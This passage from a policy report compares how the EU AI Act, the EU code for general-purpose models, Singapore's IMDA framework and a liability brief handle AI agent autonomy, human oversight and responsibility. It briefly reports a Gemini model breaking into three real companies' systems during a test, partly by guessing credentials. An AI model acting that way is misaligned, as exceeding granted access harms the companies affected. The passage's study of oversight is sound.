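The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, come closer to meeting that criticism. The 2024 text requires human oversight to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. The provider must make oversight possible, and the organization using the system must assign competent people to it. Under these rules, autonomy depends partly on how the system is deployed, and the two organizations share responsibility. The bank's coding agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, though, so the bank would be largely free to set its own approval rule.

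The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2, 2027 (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, describes this as a 16-month delay and notes that the EU did not roll back anything already in force. The parts of the law that deal most directly with human oversight will therefore take effect well after the rules for general-purpose models.

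The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, distinguishes a model's ability to operate autonomously from the level of human oversight. It classes the first as a capability and groups the second with affordances, and it treats capabilities, propensities and affordances as different sources of systemic risk. A provider that follows the code therefore has to consider both what its model could do alone and how closely people are likely to supervise it.

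Responsibility under the code still rests with the model's provider. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must allocate four responsibilities within its organization: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

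A provider can't supervise every customer's agent. Gipiškis and colleagues suggest that the provider advise customers against using its model to build highly autonomous systems, or forbid them to. A ban in a contract gives the provider grounds to cut off a customer, but it won't stop someone who has downloaded the weights.

Some of the most serious recent incidents happened before any customer was involved. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that one of Google's Gemini models got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials. Google had built the model and was running it, so it is fairly clear who was responsible, but Soares found legal experts questioning how far European regulators' powers extend. One possible gap is that the rules for general-purpose models cover only models put on the market, as Gipiškis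 and colleagues note. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore has written guidance specifically on agents for organizations that deploy them, whether they build or buy them. Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed the field in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* and found no other formal governance framework devoted to agentic AI, including in the EU and the United States.

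IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy. Autonomy is how much the agent can decide for itself how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. An agent that can search and read any file by itself, but can't change anything, has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. An agent that can browse the web and modify files, but needs approval at each step, has less autonomy and a larger action-space.

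This is closer to Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy and agency than to the two scales in "Levels of AGI". IMDA also calls the action-space "capabilities", but by that it means what an agent's tools let it do, not how well its model performs. The organization assesses performance later, when it tests the agent before deployment.

IMDA treats autonomy mainly as making errors more likely, because an agent that plans its own work is less predictable than one that follows a fixed procedure. The agent's access to data and the reversibility of its actions affect how bad an error would be. In the expected-harm formula, more autonomy would therefore raise p, and a larger action-space would raise s. Approval steps, which determine the catch rate, are a separate safeguard. IMDA recommends auditing whether they still work, for example by tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent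 and how quickly they respond.

IMDA's framework treats autonomy as a property of the deployment. It holds the organization that deploys an agent, and the people who oversee it, accountable for what the agent does, however autonomous it is. IMDA recommends that organizations use contracts to define their suppliers' obligations to them. It also advises them to enforce limits in software where possible, because an agent may ignore or lose track of an instruction in its prompt.

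One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can set autonomy for each kind of task. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle its staff's IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
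| 60% | password resets, access requests | resolve the request with the employee who made it, without an engineer |
| 30% | diagnosing failed connections between systems | find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | security changes, releases to live systems | nothing |

This arrangement avoids giving a whole system one autonomy level, as ExxonMobil does. But Dayos may be too confident that every action in the largest group is reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again but can't undo whatever the impostor did in the meantime. Dayos audits a sample of these requests biweekly, which may be too late.

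The drug company MSD uses five levels of agency to decide how much review an agent needs. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, and those at higher levels go to specialists. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels and is building software that enforces its policies while agents run. It plans to have this software in place before enabling those levels.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

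Interface proposes shifting liability from users to developers as an agent's autonomy rises, modeled on UK law for self-driving vehicles. When a vehicle is driving itself, the law doesn't treat the person inside as the driver. An insurer quickly compensates the victim of an accident and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or software developer if they were at fault.

The underlying principle is that whoever has more control over an agent should bear more of the liability. The brief defines five levels by how general an agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and what it can access. At the lower levels, users direct the agent and would bear most of the liability. At Levels 4 and 5 they control much less, so developers would bear more. The brief is inconsistent about Level 3. In its summary, responsibility begins to shift toward developers at that level, but its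 main text still describes users as in charge. Level 5 agents might justify strict liability, which would require developers to pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

Interface expects this to give developers a reason to build better controls. If they faced more liability for a Level 5 agent than for a Level 3 agent, they might, for example, add approval steps for payments. But they could also add steps that do little except shift blame to the user. Anthropic's paid testers let most dangerous commands through, so a prompt that makes the user legally responsible may not give her much control. The brief partly addresses this by saying that developers should provide safeguards for when human oversight falls short and consider how a reasonable average person would interact with the system.

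The opposite danger is that users will hand everything to a very autonomous agent because they expect the developer to pay. Interface therefore wants users to remain responsible for choosing and deploying agents carefully. This matters most when the user can change the agent's autonomy level. Someone who turns off every approval step has less control over what happens next, but she gave up that control herself, so it would be strange if this reduced her liability.

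An important weakness in the comparison with vehicles is that the UK requires official authorization before a self-driving vehicle goes on the road, while agents need no similar authorization. Autonomy certificates could partly fill this gap, but they would certify how an agent involves its user, not that it is safe.

The brief also has only two categories, developers and users, which leaves out the organization that deploys the agent. In the bank example, a developer built the agent and an engineer gave it instructions, but the bank decided which releases needed approval. If the agent released faulty code, IMDA's framework would hold the bank accountable as the deployer, while Interface's two categories leave unclear how much of the liability the bank should bear.
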